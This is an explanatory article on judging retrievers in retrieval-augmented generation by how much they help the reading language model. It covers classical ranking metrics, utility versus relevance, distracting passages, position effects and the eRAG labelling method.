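# Judging retrievers by how much they help the language model that reads their results

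## What retrieval metrics measure and what they are asked to predict

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the documents in a large collection that meet a person's need for information, as web search engines do. Researchers compare search methods using numerical scores called metrics, and the best-known metrics were developed when people read the results. Today a large language model often reads them instead. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component supplies documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers use RAG because a model on its own has no information about events after its training and sometimes invents facts.

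A RAG system starts from a query, such as "where does the story the great gatsby take place". The retriever scores the documents in the collection against the query and returns a ranked list of the best ones. The system copies the top *k* documents, often between five and fifty, into the prompt next to the question. The reader, a language model that papers also call the generator, then writes the answer. The documents are mostly short passages. For example, Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cut Wikipedia into pieces of at most 100 words. A retriever can have several stages. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The organisers of its 2025 RAG track offered participants a pipeline that merged the top 1,000 passages from each of two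 search models, then used further models to reorder the merged list and keep 100 (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

Anyone building a system in which a language model reads retrieved documents has to choose one retriever from many candidates. They usually compare each candidate's list with documents already marked as relevant and pick the highest scorer. In doing so, they are predicting that the retriever with the better list will also lead to the better answer.

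### Where relevance labels come from

A relevance label is a judgment of whether a document is relevant to a query, given as a yes or no or as a grade on a scale. The judge assigns it without considering any particular reader. Documents, queries and the labels that connect them make up a test collection, which researchers can use to score a new retriever without asking people for more labels.

Relevance judgments traditionally come from human assessors. Since nobody can check every document against every query, organisers use pooling, in which assessors look only at documents that some search has already returned and everything else counts as irrelevant. *IR evaluation methods for retrieving highly relevant documents* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2017, a reprint of a 2000 conference paper) describes an early graded collection whose pool came from hundreds of different searches over 53,893 newspaper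 articles. Four assessors, two journalists and two information specialists, graded the pooled articles from 0 (not about the subject) to 3 (the subject is the main theme). When more than one assessor graded an article, their grades matched in 73% of cases, differed by one point in 21% and differed by two or three points in 6%.

Longer questions make passages harder to judge. The 2025 TREC track used queries of two or three sentences that covered several topics, so the organisers split each query into sub-questions. A passage got a 2 if it answered one sub-question, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. The assessors had time to cover 22 of the 105 queries and could judge only the three highest-priority submissions from each group.

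If a question has a known answer, a program can label passages more cheaply than a human assessor by marking as relevant every passage that contains the answer string. Salemi and Zamani point out that this method fails when the task is to write a long text or to classify a claim as "true" or "false", because no document contains the expected output. The method also misses passages that help a reader without containing the string, and it accepts some that contain the string but don't help. For the question of where *The Great Gatsby* is set, a program searching for "Long Island" would accept a passage about Long Island's place in American literature that doesn't mention the novel's setting.

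The third source is a language model acting as judge. With UMBRELA, a widely used prompt, the model grades a passage from 0 to 3, where 1 means that it "seems related to the query but does not answer it", as reproduced in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025). In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) instead gave their judge both the question and the accepted answers and asked for a yes or no. Two different models labelled 1,500 passages this way and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.85 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). That agreement is high, but this is an easy version of the task because the judge already has the answer and only two grades to choose from.

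### Six metrics on one list

Suppose a retriever returns five documents, the ones at ranks 2 and 4 are relevant, and the collection holds no other relevant documents. Let $rel_i = 1$ if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and $0$ otherwise, and let $R$ be the number of relevant documents in the whole collection, which is 2 here.

Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the retriever found:

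$$P@k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i \qquad\qquad Recall@k = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i$$

The list scores 2/5 = 0.4 on precision and 2/2 = 1 on recall. The hit ratio is a cruder metric that equals 1 if at least one of the top *k* documents is relevant and 0 otherwise, so this list scores 1.

None of these three depends on the order of the documents within the top five. Reciprocal rank does. It is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, so the example scores 1/2 = 0.5. Averaged over a set of queries $Q$, it becomes the mean reciprocal rank (MRR):

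$$MRR = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\frac{1}{rank_q}$$

Average precision takes every relevant document into account. It computes the precision at each rank where a relevant document appears, adds these values up and divides by $R$:

$$AP = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P@i \cdot rel_i$$

Precision is 1/2 at rank 2 and 2/4 at rank 4, so AP = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of AP over all queries.

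Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) can use graded labels as well as binary ones. It adds up the grades, divides each by a number that grows slowly with rank, and then compares the total with that of the best possible ordering (IDCG):

$$DCG@k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} \qquad\qquad NDCG@k = \frac{DCG@k}{IDCG@k}$$

For the example, DCG is 1/log₂3 + 1/log₂5 = 0.631 + 0.431 = 1.062. The ideal list would have its relevant documents at ranks 1 and 2, for a total of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631, so NDCG is 0.65. Two versions of this metric are in use. Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided by the logarithm of the rank itself and left rank 1 undiscounted. With base 2, rank 2 also keeps its full value, so the same list would score 1.5/2 = 0.75. An NDCG figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which discount was used.

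The effect of order is clearest when the same five documents are rearranged. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, scored all ten arrangements of two relevant and three irrelevant documents. The table shows the best arrangement, the worst and the worked example. Its recall and hit ratio values follow from the definitions.

| Ranks of the relevant documents | Precision | Recall | Hit ratio | Reciprocal rank | Average precision | NDCG |
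|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.651 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.325 | 0.501 |

When many documents are relevant, a retriever can rank its top results well and still have low recall. The best retrieval submission at TREC 2025 reached an NDCG of 0.69 over its first 30 passages, but its recall over 100 passages was only 0.23.

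### The person inside the discount

Järvelin and Kekäläinen give a relevant document less credit at rank 4 than at rank 1 because of how people read ranked results. The further down a document is, the less likely the user is to look at it, because of the time and effort involved and what the user has already learned from the documents above.

Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, turned this into explicit probabilities. In his account a person starts at the top, reads one document after another and stops at some rank. For DCG, the probability of stopping at rank $k$ is

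$$P(k) = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)} - \frac{1}{\log_2(k+2)}$$

which makes the probability of reaching rank $k$ at all equal to $1/\log_2(k+1)$. This person certainly sees the first document, sees the second with probability 0.63 and the fourth with probability 0.43. The DCG of the worked example, 1.06, is then simply the number of relevant documents that the person can expect to see.

The other metrics correspond to different kinds of users. Precision at *k* fits a user who reads exactly *k* documents and then stops, a model that *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) calls simplified. Average precision fits a user who stops only at a relevant document, is equally likely to stop at any of them, and gains the precision reached at that point. Reciprocal rank suits a user who wants one correct result. Moffat illustrates this with an invented market study in which such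 users would pay one cent for a list with a relevant document on top, half a cent if it is second, and a third of a cent if it is third.

These are empirical claims about behaviour, and some fit the evidence better than others. Carterette reports that click logs agree more closely with rank-biased precision, in which the person stops with the same fixed probability after every document, than with DCG, even though DCG remained more popular. Moffat's defence of the whole family depends on the same link to behaviour. He argues that a metric maps ranked lists to numbers, and that these numbers are meaningful as long as each is justified by something outside the metric, namely how useful that list is to the people who read it. He was responding to critics who wanted metric values to be evenly spaced, but his argument also implies that the numbers need a new justification when the consumer changes.

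A language model receives everything in the top *k* and nothing below it, rather than scanning down the list until it gives up, so the probability of "seeing" a document is 1 up to the cutoff and 0 after it. All three lists in the table give the model the same five documents, yet their NDCG ranges from 0.50 to 1. Models do have position effects of their own, but *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025) found that shuffling realistic retrieved passages at random gave accuracy statistically equivalent to that of more sophisticated orderings. Rank still determines which passages reach the model. If the developer has not yet settled on *k*, or plans to cut the list at 5 for one model and at 20 for another, a retriever that ranks good passages high is the safer choice.

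Irrelevant documents also affect a model differently than they do a person. A person skims past them and loses a few seconds, so the classical metrics score every irrelevant document as zero. A model processes the whole prompt, and a distractor, a passage that resembles an answer without containing one, can lead it to a wrong reply. Each metric above also treats documents as separate contributions, but the reader can combine two passages, or gain nothing from a second copy of the same facts. Metrics that count distinct facts, or nuggets, account for this repetition.

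### Scoring the answer instead

An alternative to scoring the ranked list is end-to-end evaluation, in which the researcher runs the complete system and scores its answer. For short factual questions, the score can be exact match with a reference answer, and for fact-checking it can be the share of correct verdicts. Longer answers are harder to score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers automatic word-overlap scores of limited use for them, because there is often no single right answer, and turns to human or model judges.

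Such a test isolates the retriever's effect only if everything else stays the same. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) compared four versions of one retriever, trained with different biases about where in a passage the answer tends to appear. The reader, its prompt, the collection and the order of the passages stayed fixed. The reader also used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next word, so it introduced no randomness. Any difference in the answers therefore came from retrieval. The bias carried through to the answers. When the reader got a single passage, an index of how unevenly accuracy varied with the answer's position was 0.448 for the most skewed retriever and 0.104 for the balanced one.

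People still use retrieval metrics when the goal is answer quality, because measuring answer quality directly has three drawbacks.

Judging retrievers by the language model's answers takes a lot of computation. The model must generate a new answer for every new list, even one that holds the same passages in a different order. There are 53,130 ways to choose five passages from 25 candidates, and more than six million if order counts. Trappolini and colleagues sampled ten such lists per question for their experiments. Long prompts add to the computation, because a standard transformer's running time grows with the square of its input length. In Salemi and Zamani's tests, end-to-end evaluation on one question-answering dataset took 918 seconds and used up to 75 gigabytes of graphics memory for a single query with 50 documents, even though the reader had 60 million parameters, which is tiny by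 current standards. Feeding the same reader one document at a time took 351 seconds and, with a query's documents processed in parallel, 4.9 gigabytes.

Another drawback is noise from the reader, which can give a bad answer from a good list. Trappolini and colleagues let an oracle choose the five best passages for each question according to binary labels, which put a relevant passage in front of the reader for 87% of the questions. A perfect reader would have answered those 87% correctly and declined to answer the rest. The six actual readers got between 71.6% and 78.4% right. The readers caused this shortfall, and also the spread of nearly seven points between them, since they worked from the same passages. A model that already knows the answer can also reply correctly over a useless list, which makes the retriever look better than it is. To prevent this, Trappolini and colleagues told the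 readers to decline to answer when the documents lacked the information, and gave no credit for a correct answer over a list without a relevant passage.

The third drawback matters most to people who train retrievers. An end-to-end score rates the list as a whole, so it doesn't show how much each document helped. If the reader answers correctly from the five documents in the worked example, the score doesn't show whether the document at rank 2 or the one at rank 4 was responsible, or whether either alone would have been enough. Finding out by brute force requires running the reader on every subset of the list, which takes 32 runs for five documents. Salemi and Zamani note that methods for improving a ranking often need feedback on individual documents, the kind that clicks used to provide.

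Reader-based metrics are meant to reflect how retrieval affects the answer, using less computation than a full evaluation of the reader's answers. They score documents or lists with the reader itself, typically by running it on something smaller than the full list or by using its probabilities without generating a complete answer. The developer can then combine those scores much as NDCG or precision combines human labels. The usefulness of these metrics depends on how well they agree with the full evaluation.

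### Measuring the agreement

Researchers express that agreement as a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. Suppose four retrievers, A to D, have the following invented scores.

| Retriever | Metric | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Kendall's tau is the number of retriever pairs that the two columns put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Only B and C are in opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank in its column and measures how closely the two sets of ranks follow a straight line, which gives 0.8 here. Pearson's r does the same with the scores themselves, so it also reflects the size of the differences, and it comes to 0.84. If D's accuracy rose to 0.95, r would fall to 0.82, but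 tau and rho would not change because D already had the highest accuracy.

The three coefficients are equal when both scores can only be 0 or 1, as with the hit ratio and exact match on a single question, and the formula for tau corrects for ties. This is why Salemi and Zamani often report the same value for tau and rho.

A correlation across individual queries can differ greatly from one across systems averaged over many queries. For the 22 hand-judged queries at TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues found a high Kendall's tau between the ranking of systems by human labels and their ranking by labels from an ensemble of language models, with much more scatter for single queries. Yet in a separate task, where participants' automatic judges tried to reproduce the human grades for each passage, the best agreed with the assessors on only 30% to 34% of passages. Human assessors also often disagree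 with each other on a document while the order of systems barely changes, according to earlier studies that *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) reviews. Mistakes on single documents partly cancel in an average, provided that they do not favour one system over another. Language models used as judges may not meet that condition, since the same paper cites evidence that they favour systems built on language models.

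A stable order of systems is therefore weak evidence that the relevance labels are right. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a deliberately naive baseline that keeps a first batch of human judgments and labels every remaining document irrelevant. Its agreement with the true labels was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of −0.34. Its ranking of the systems by precision and recall over the top 50 still correlated with the correct ranking at a rho of 0.70.

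## Where relevance and usefulness to a model come apart

A relevance label doesn't record whether a document helped its reader. Information scientists were arguing about the difference between relevance and usefulness decades before language models began to read search results.

### Cooper and the value of a search

In 1971, the information scientist William S. Cooper published a logical definition of relevance, which Mizzaro (1997) gives in *Relevance*. A sentence is relevant to a question if it belongs to a minimal set of statements that together entail an answer, meaning that the answer no longer follows if any statement is removed. Suppose a collection contains the sentences "*The Great Gatsby* takes place in West Egg" and "West Egg is a village on Long Island". Both are needed to entail that the novel takes place on Long Island, so both are relevant. A sentence about the author's childhood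 is irrelevant because the inference works without it.

This definition doesn't refer to the person asking. Two years later, in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, Cooper (1973) argued that the person is what matters. He held that a user's own estimate of what the output was worth to them would be a near-ideal measure, if anyone could quantify it properly. In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973), he measured that worth as the number of "utiles", such as dollars, that users would have given up in exchange for using the system. Utility in this sense depends on a document's accuracy, credibility and recency as well as its topic.

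Cooper conceded that his ideal procedure was impractical, so he asked how to choose a substitute. One way is to check how plausible the simplifying assumptions are that lead from the ideal to the substitute. The other is to test by experiment whether the substitute agrees with the ideal. People who design metrics for RAG still use both methods. They challenge assumptions, for example by arguing that a language model doesn't read from the top down and stop, and they test for agreement by correlating a metric with answer accuracy.

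In *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, a reply to Cooper, Soergel objected to asking users how satisfied they were. He thought utility should be the improvement in how well the user performs their task. A lawyer may be pleased with the three precedents a search found and still lose the case because of a fourth it missed. This led Soergel to defend recall, which Cooper thought meaningless by itself: in many searches it is unimportant or even harmful, and in others it is vital. Reader-based metrics are closer to Soergel's view than to Cooper's, since they measure whether the model's answer improved rather than how satisfied the model was.

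According to Mizzaro's history, researchers had also noticed several of the problems that now affect RAG. Wilson pointed out in 1968 that a document on the right topic may not interest someone who already knows its contents. Goffman proved in 1964 that relevance can't be a proper measure if it depends only on how the request relates to each document separately, and not on how the documents relate to each other. Kochen noted in 1974 that users' preferences depend on the order in which documents are presented. In the early 1990s Su compared 20 measures with searchers' own verdicts on whether a search had succeeded. Seven correlated with those verdicts, but precision did not.

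Soergel's version of utility is hard to measure directly with human readers, because a person who has read a document can't unread it. A researcher therefore can't test the same person on the same question with and without the document. A language model doesn't remember earlier runs, so a researcher can test it both ways.

### Utility as the difference between two answers

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, turn those two runs into a definition. The utility of a passage $d$ to a reader $M$ on a query $q$ is

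$$U_M(d, q) = A_{\text{with } d} - A_{\text{closed-book}}$$

where the first term scores the answer the reader gives with the passage in its prompt and the second scores its closed-book answer, given with no passage at all. Each score is 1 if the answer contains one of the accepted reference answers and 0 otherwise. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| Closed-book answer | Answer with the passage | Utility |
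|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

Zhang and colleagues derive three conditions that a passage must meet to score +1. The model must lack the knowledge to answer without the passage, the passage must contain information relevant to the query, and the model must be able to understand and use that information. A relevance label covers only the second condition. It depends only on the query and the passage, whereas utility also depends on the model, so the same passage can have a different utility for each model.

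The definition is too coarse to capture some harms. If a reader abstains when asked closed-book but gives a confident wrong answer once it has the passage, both responses have an accuracy of 0. The passage therefore gets a utility of 0, although it has left the user worse off. Measuring this harm requires counting abstentions separately from wrong answers.

### Relevant passages that don't help

If a model answers "Long Island" without any documents when asked where *The Great Gatsby* is set, a passage that states the setting has a utility of 0 for that model. The same passage has a utility of 1 for a smaller model that guesses Chicago without it and answers correctly after reading it. The passage's relevance label is the same in both cases.

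Whether that 0 is fair depends on what the system is for. Zhang and colleagues accept that a passage can be valuable even when it doesn't change the answer, because the system can cite it and users can check it. Trappolini and colleagues gave no credit for a correct answer when the list contained no relevant passage, so the model needed one even if it could have answered from memory. Similarly, if a company wants an assistant to answer from the company's policy documents, subtracting the closed-book score would mark down passages the assistant should use.

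A passage can also contain the answer in a form that a particular model can't use. In *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics*, Hua, Castellucci and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about who lives in the blue house in *Balamory*, a British children's television programme. The document is a table of characters whose cells have run together into continuous text, so the name Edie McCredie is followed by the actor's name, "Bus driver" and "Blue garage / house", with nothing to mark the columns. Without the document, both Qwen-2-1.5B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 answered incorrectly. With it, Phi-4 correctly answered Edie McCredie, while the smaller model answered Mr. and Mrs. Green. The results were consistent across 50 samples from each model, and Hua and colleagues think the format was probably the obstacle.

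By the formula, the table has a utility of 1 for Phi-4 and 0 for the small Qwen model. A human assessor would correctly label the table relevant, but using that label to predict usefulness would give the wrong answer for the Qwen model.

Redundancy is a different problem because it depends on the other passages in the list. Suppose the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and two passages both state that Willie Nelson wrote it for *Honeysuckle Rose*. Either passage alone corrects the answer of a reader that didn't know this, but once one is in the prompt, the other adds nothing. The formula scores passages one at a time and gives both a 1, so five near-copies score as well as five passages that each contribute something new. It makes the opposite mistake with the two sentences about West Egg, which together settle the question but may each score 0 because the reader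 still answers wrongly with only one of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both limits, which are why some researchers score whole sets of documents.

These examples show that relevance and utility can differ, but not how often the difference matters. Zhang and colleagues studied this with four readers (Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3) on six question-answering datasets. They identified the passages with positive utility for each reader, then gave every reader three kinds of evidence: its own useful passages, those of the other readers, and the passages human annotators had marked as correct evidence. Each reader did best with its own useful passages.

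That result is partly built in, because a reader's own passages are by definition the ones that led it to a correct answer on the same question. The results for human-annotated passages are more informative. These were often the second-best choice, so passages that people had picked without any model in mind frequently beat passages tailored to a different model. The same study also had models judge which passages would be useful. Every reader did best with passages picked by a stronger model, rather than with its own picks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods don't capture what is specific to each model. The results also suggest that much of a passage's usefulness is common to all readers, and that relevance labels can capture that part.

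### Irrelevant passages that mislead

The score of 0 that classical metrics give an irrelevant document is often too generous when a language model is the reader, and Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure by how much. They give the reader a question and a single irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage or to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain an answer. Since the passage is irrelevant, the reader should always abstain. The distracting effect is the probability that it doesn't:

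$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1 and takes little computation, because it can be calculated from the probability the model assigns to abstaining, without generating an answer. To make sure the passages were irrelevant, Amiraz and colleagues removed any that contained the reference answer or that let a separate model infer it.

One weakness of the score is that it counts a reader as distracted if it ignores the instruction and answers from memory, even correctly. Amiraz and colleagues respond that this would inflate the scores of all passages for a given question about equally, so those passages can still be compared with each other. But this doesn't justify their cut-offs for "hard" distractors (scores above 0.8) and "weak" ones (scores below 0.2), which apply across questions. The best support for the cut-offs is that hard distractors do lower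 accuracy.

The question about "On the Road Again" comes from their study. They gave Falcon-3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, a relevant passage that linked the song to *Honeysuckle Rose*, followed by a passage about the film *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The second passage called the idea that the song first appeared in that film "just a popular misconception", but the model still answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. When the researchers replaced that passage with one about other Willie Nelson songs in other films, the model answered correctly.

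A language model wrote the misleading passage. Amiraz and colleagues asked it for four kinds: passages on a related topic, passages about a hypothetical situation with a different answer, passages that state a wrong answer in order to deny it, and passages that present a wrong answer as uncertain. On average, the uncertain kind was the most distracting and the related-topic kind the least. Ordinary retrieval followed by a reranker (a slower model that reorders the top results) supplied the most distracting passage for a question more often than any other method, but for about 48% of questions another method supplied a more distracting one.

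Models differ greatly in how easily such passages mislead them. The misleading passage about the song had a distracting effect of at least 0.97 for the three models with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. Yet Amiraz and colleagues describe the distracting effect as an intrinsic characteristic of the passage, since the scores correlate strongly between models. The effect can be intrinsic in this sense and still vary in size between models, because they measured the correlation with Spearman's rho, which compares orderings. A large model and a small one can rank passages similarly even if almost none of the passages mislead the large model.

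Adding a weak distractor next to the correct passage lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points across seven models, compared with the correct passage alone. A hard distractor lowered it by 6 to 11 points. Even Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, fell from 81.1% to 75.2%. The questions came from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and the results with a distractor are averaged over both orders of the two passages.

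Trappolini and colleagues used the same cut-offs to test the classical metrics. They surrounded one relevant passage with either four weak distractors or four hard ones and compared the share of correct answers.

| Reader | Four weak distractors | Four hard distractors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 81.1% | 75.6% | 5.6 |
| Llama 8B | 89.4% | 82.2% | 7.2 |
| Llama 70B | 90.3% | 83.5% | 6.8 |
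| Gemma 4B | 84.0% | 78.9% | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 |
| Qwen 7B | 87.8% | 78.7% | 9.1 |

Precision is 0.2 for both kinds of list, and NDCG, average precision and reciprocal rank are also equal as long as the relevant passage is at the same rank. A developer who compared two retrievers with these metrics would find no difference between them, but picking the wrong one would lower accuracy on questions like these by between 5 and 9 points.

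Four models appear in both studies. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered their accuracy by 4.9 to 7.9 points, and replacing four weak distractors with four hard ones lowered it by 5.6 to 9.1. A single misleading passage seems to cause most of the drop. This comparison is rough, because Amiraz and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference string, while Trappolini and colleagues had another language model judge the answers.

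Both experiments used lists that the researchers assembled by hand. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) examined what retrievers actually return. With retrievers that match questions and passages by meaning, more than 60% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages. Pipelines that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. The likely explanation is that irrelevant passages rank highly because they resemble an answer, and the same resemblance misleads the model that reads them. Amiraz and colleagues found that adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top positions.

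A better retriever can still help the reader. With five passages in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 51.2% of questions correctly when the passages came from BM25, a keyword-matching method, and 68.0% when they came from a stronger retriever that matches by meaning. The extra relevant passages helped far more than the accompanying distractors hurt. Ignoring distractors is more likely to matter when a developer is choosing between two strong retrievers that find about the same number of relevant passages.

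Developers can also make the reader harder to mislead. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 questions paired with the most distracting passages they could find. On other questions from Natural Questions, its accuracy rose from 12.8% to 32.0% with passage lists that had no relevant passage, and from 56.7% to 59.8% with lists that had one. A measurement of how much a passage harms a reader therefore applies only to the version of the reader that was tested.

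### Irrelevant passages that do nothing

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) suggested that some irrelevant passages might help the model. When the prompt already held four retrieved documents, filling the rest of it with random Wikipedia passages unrelated to the question raised accuracy by up to 0.07, a relative gain of 35%. Accuracy also rose when the random text came from Reddit. If this held generally, a passage with a relevance label of 0 could still be useful, and developers would have a reason to add irrelevant text to their prompts.

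Hua and colleagues repeated part of this with newer models. They gave each reader one correct passage plus four others, which were either random or the top four results from a retriever.

| Reader | With four random passages | With four retrieved passages | Questions only the random list got right | Questions only the retrieved list got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 91.4% | 87.0% | 186 | 58 |
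| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88.2% | 80.3% | 321 | 93 |

The choice made no difference for most of the 2,889 questions, with 2,645 ties for Phi-4 and 2,475 for Qwen. On the rest, the random passages won more than three times as often as they lost. A score based on relevance would still favor the other passages, since random passages are always the least relevant.

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that random documents can be useful to a model, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. It compares random passages with retrieved ones and never tests the correct passage alone, so the same gap would appear if the retrieved passages misled the model and the random ones had no effect. That is the simpler explanation, given how much hard distractors hurt performance in the other experiments.

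Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) make the missing comparison in *The Powerless Noise*. They first reproduced the 2024 result with the original set-up, then examined the set-up itself. *The Power of Noise* had used 7-billion-parameter models compressed to 4-bit precision, and had given them the instructions and documents as raw text, without the chat format in which the Llama model had learned to follow instructions. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the software cut off every output after 15. A model that opens with a phrase like "According to the documents provided, the answer to the question is" can reach that limit before it gives the answer.

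Mazuryk and colleagues used the chat format, raised the limit to 100 tokens, reworded the instruction and tried four more recent models. Accuracy without the random passages went up, and the benefit of adding them disappeared for several of the newer models and became much weaker for Llama 3. When they analyzed the errors, they found that truncated and malformed answers accounted for a substantial part of the original pattern. The numbers in the 2024 paper are at least consistent with this. A rise of 0.07 that is a 35% relative increase implies a starting accuracy of only about 0.20, so many of the failures could have had causes unrelated to retrieval.

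Random passages therefore look harmless and, under ordinary prompting, not especially helpful, so the classical score of 0 is about right for them. But a retriever rarely returns random passages. The irrelevant documents it returns were selected because they resemble the question, and a score of 0 is least accurate for those.

### Where the passage sits in the prompt

Relevance metrics and model accuracy can also respond differently when the same passages are reordered. Trappolini and colleagues moved one relevant passage down a list of irrelevant ones and plotted the accuracy of Qwen 7B against the metrics. NDCG, MAP and MRR fell steadily, but accuracy followed a U shape, high at both ends of the list and lower between them, a pattern known as the lost-in-the-middle effect.

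Cuconasu and colleagues report a similar test with five passages, one relevant and four weak distractors. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 80.8% of questions correctly with the relevant passage in position 1, 79.0% in position 2 and 82.7% in position 5. Moving the relevant passage from first to last lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.39 and reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.2, even though the model was slightly more accurate with it last.

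Hard distractors, like relevant passages, have more effect at the start or end of the list. The distracting effect of a list with one hard distractor was 36–44% when the distractor came first or last, and 28–34% when it was in the middle. The effect of position mostly disappears in practice because relevant passages and hard distractors tend to appear close together in a real retriever's top five results, so any ordering that moves the relevant passages to the start or end moves distractors there too.

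Cuconasu and colleagues tested this by keeping the top five results in the retriever's order, reversing them so that the best result came right before the question, shuffling them, and trying two arrangements based on the position effects they had measured in the controlled test. Llama-3.3-70B scored between 74.3% and 75.5% across all of them. Qwen-2.5-7B varied most, from 68.5% with the retriever's order to 71.7% with the highest-ranked passages in the positions that had worked best for that model. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling for any model.

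Hua and colleagues, however, found that document position matters. They gave reader models ten documents, with the correct one placed first, fifth or last, and for each question picked the layout that left the model most confident, as measured by a score they call GROGU. This raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 66.0% with a randomly chosen layout to 69.3%, and Phi-4's from 72.9% to 74.7%. Layouts picked with the other model's confidence were no better than random ones. Position preferences therefore differ between models, and apparently between questions, so a fixed discount by rank can't exploit them, whether it favors early or late documents.

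When judging retrievers, a passage's position in the list matters much less than which passages the list contains. In the controlled test, moving the relevant passage changed Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy by at most 3.7 points, while swapping one weak distractor for a hard one lowered it by 5.2 to 7.9 points, depending on the two passages' positions. Switching from BM25 to the stronger retriever raised accuracy by almost 17 points. These tests used lists of five or ten passages and questions with short factual answers, so position could matter more in a prompt with a hundred passages or for a question that draws on several of them.

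## Scoring each document by the answer it produces alone

A direct way to find out which passages help a language model is to run it on one passage at a time and check its answers. Salemi and Zamani developed this idea into a complete evaluation method, eRAG, which they presented in 2024 at SIGIR, the main information retrieval conference. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists several papers before eRAG that scored documents by the output they led to, including a 2022 paper that Zamani co-wrote. Researchers typically used such scores to train retrievers, whereas eRAG uses them in place of relevance labels, so developers can keep the classical metrics.

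### How eRAG turns answers into labels

For each query, the developer starts from the retriever's list and does the following:

1. Run the reader on the query and a single document from the list.
2. Score the answer against the reference answer.
3. Record that score as the document's label, and repeat for every other document in the list.
4. Compute precision, NDCG or any other classical metric from the labels.

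In symbols, let $M(q, \{d\})$ be the reader's answer to query $q$ with document $d$ as its only source, let $y$ be the reference answer, and let $E$ be the measure that compares them. The label of $d$ is

$$G_q[d] = E\big(M(q, \{d\}),\, y\big)$$

$E$ is the measure used to score the full system's final answers, such as exact match for factual questions. An eRAG label records whether the reader answered correctly when given a passage, whereas a language model acting as judge estimates whether the passage is relevant.

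In the five-document list, assessors marked the documents at ranks 2 and 4 as relevant. If the reader answers correctly from the document at rank 3 alone and from the one at rank 4 alone, but wrongly from each of the others, the eRAG labels are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

| Metric | Relevance labels (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) | eRAG labels (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.500 | 0.333 |
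| Average precision | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| NDCG | 0.651 | 0.571 |

Precision stays the same because both sets of labels contain two 1s. The other metrics fall because the first document with a label of 1 is at rank 3 instead of rank 2. For average precision, the two useful documents contribute 1/3 and 2/4, which average to 0.417.

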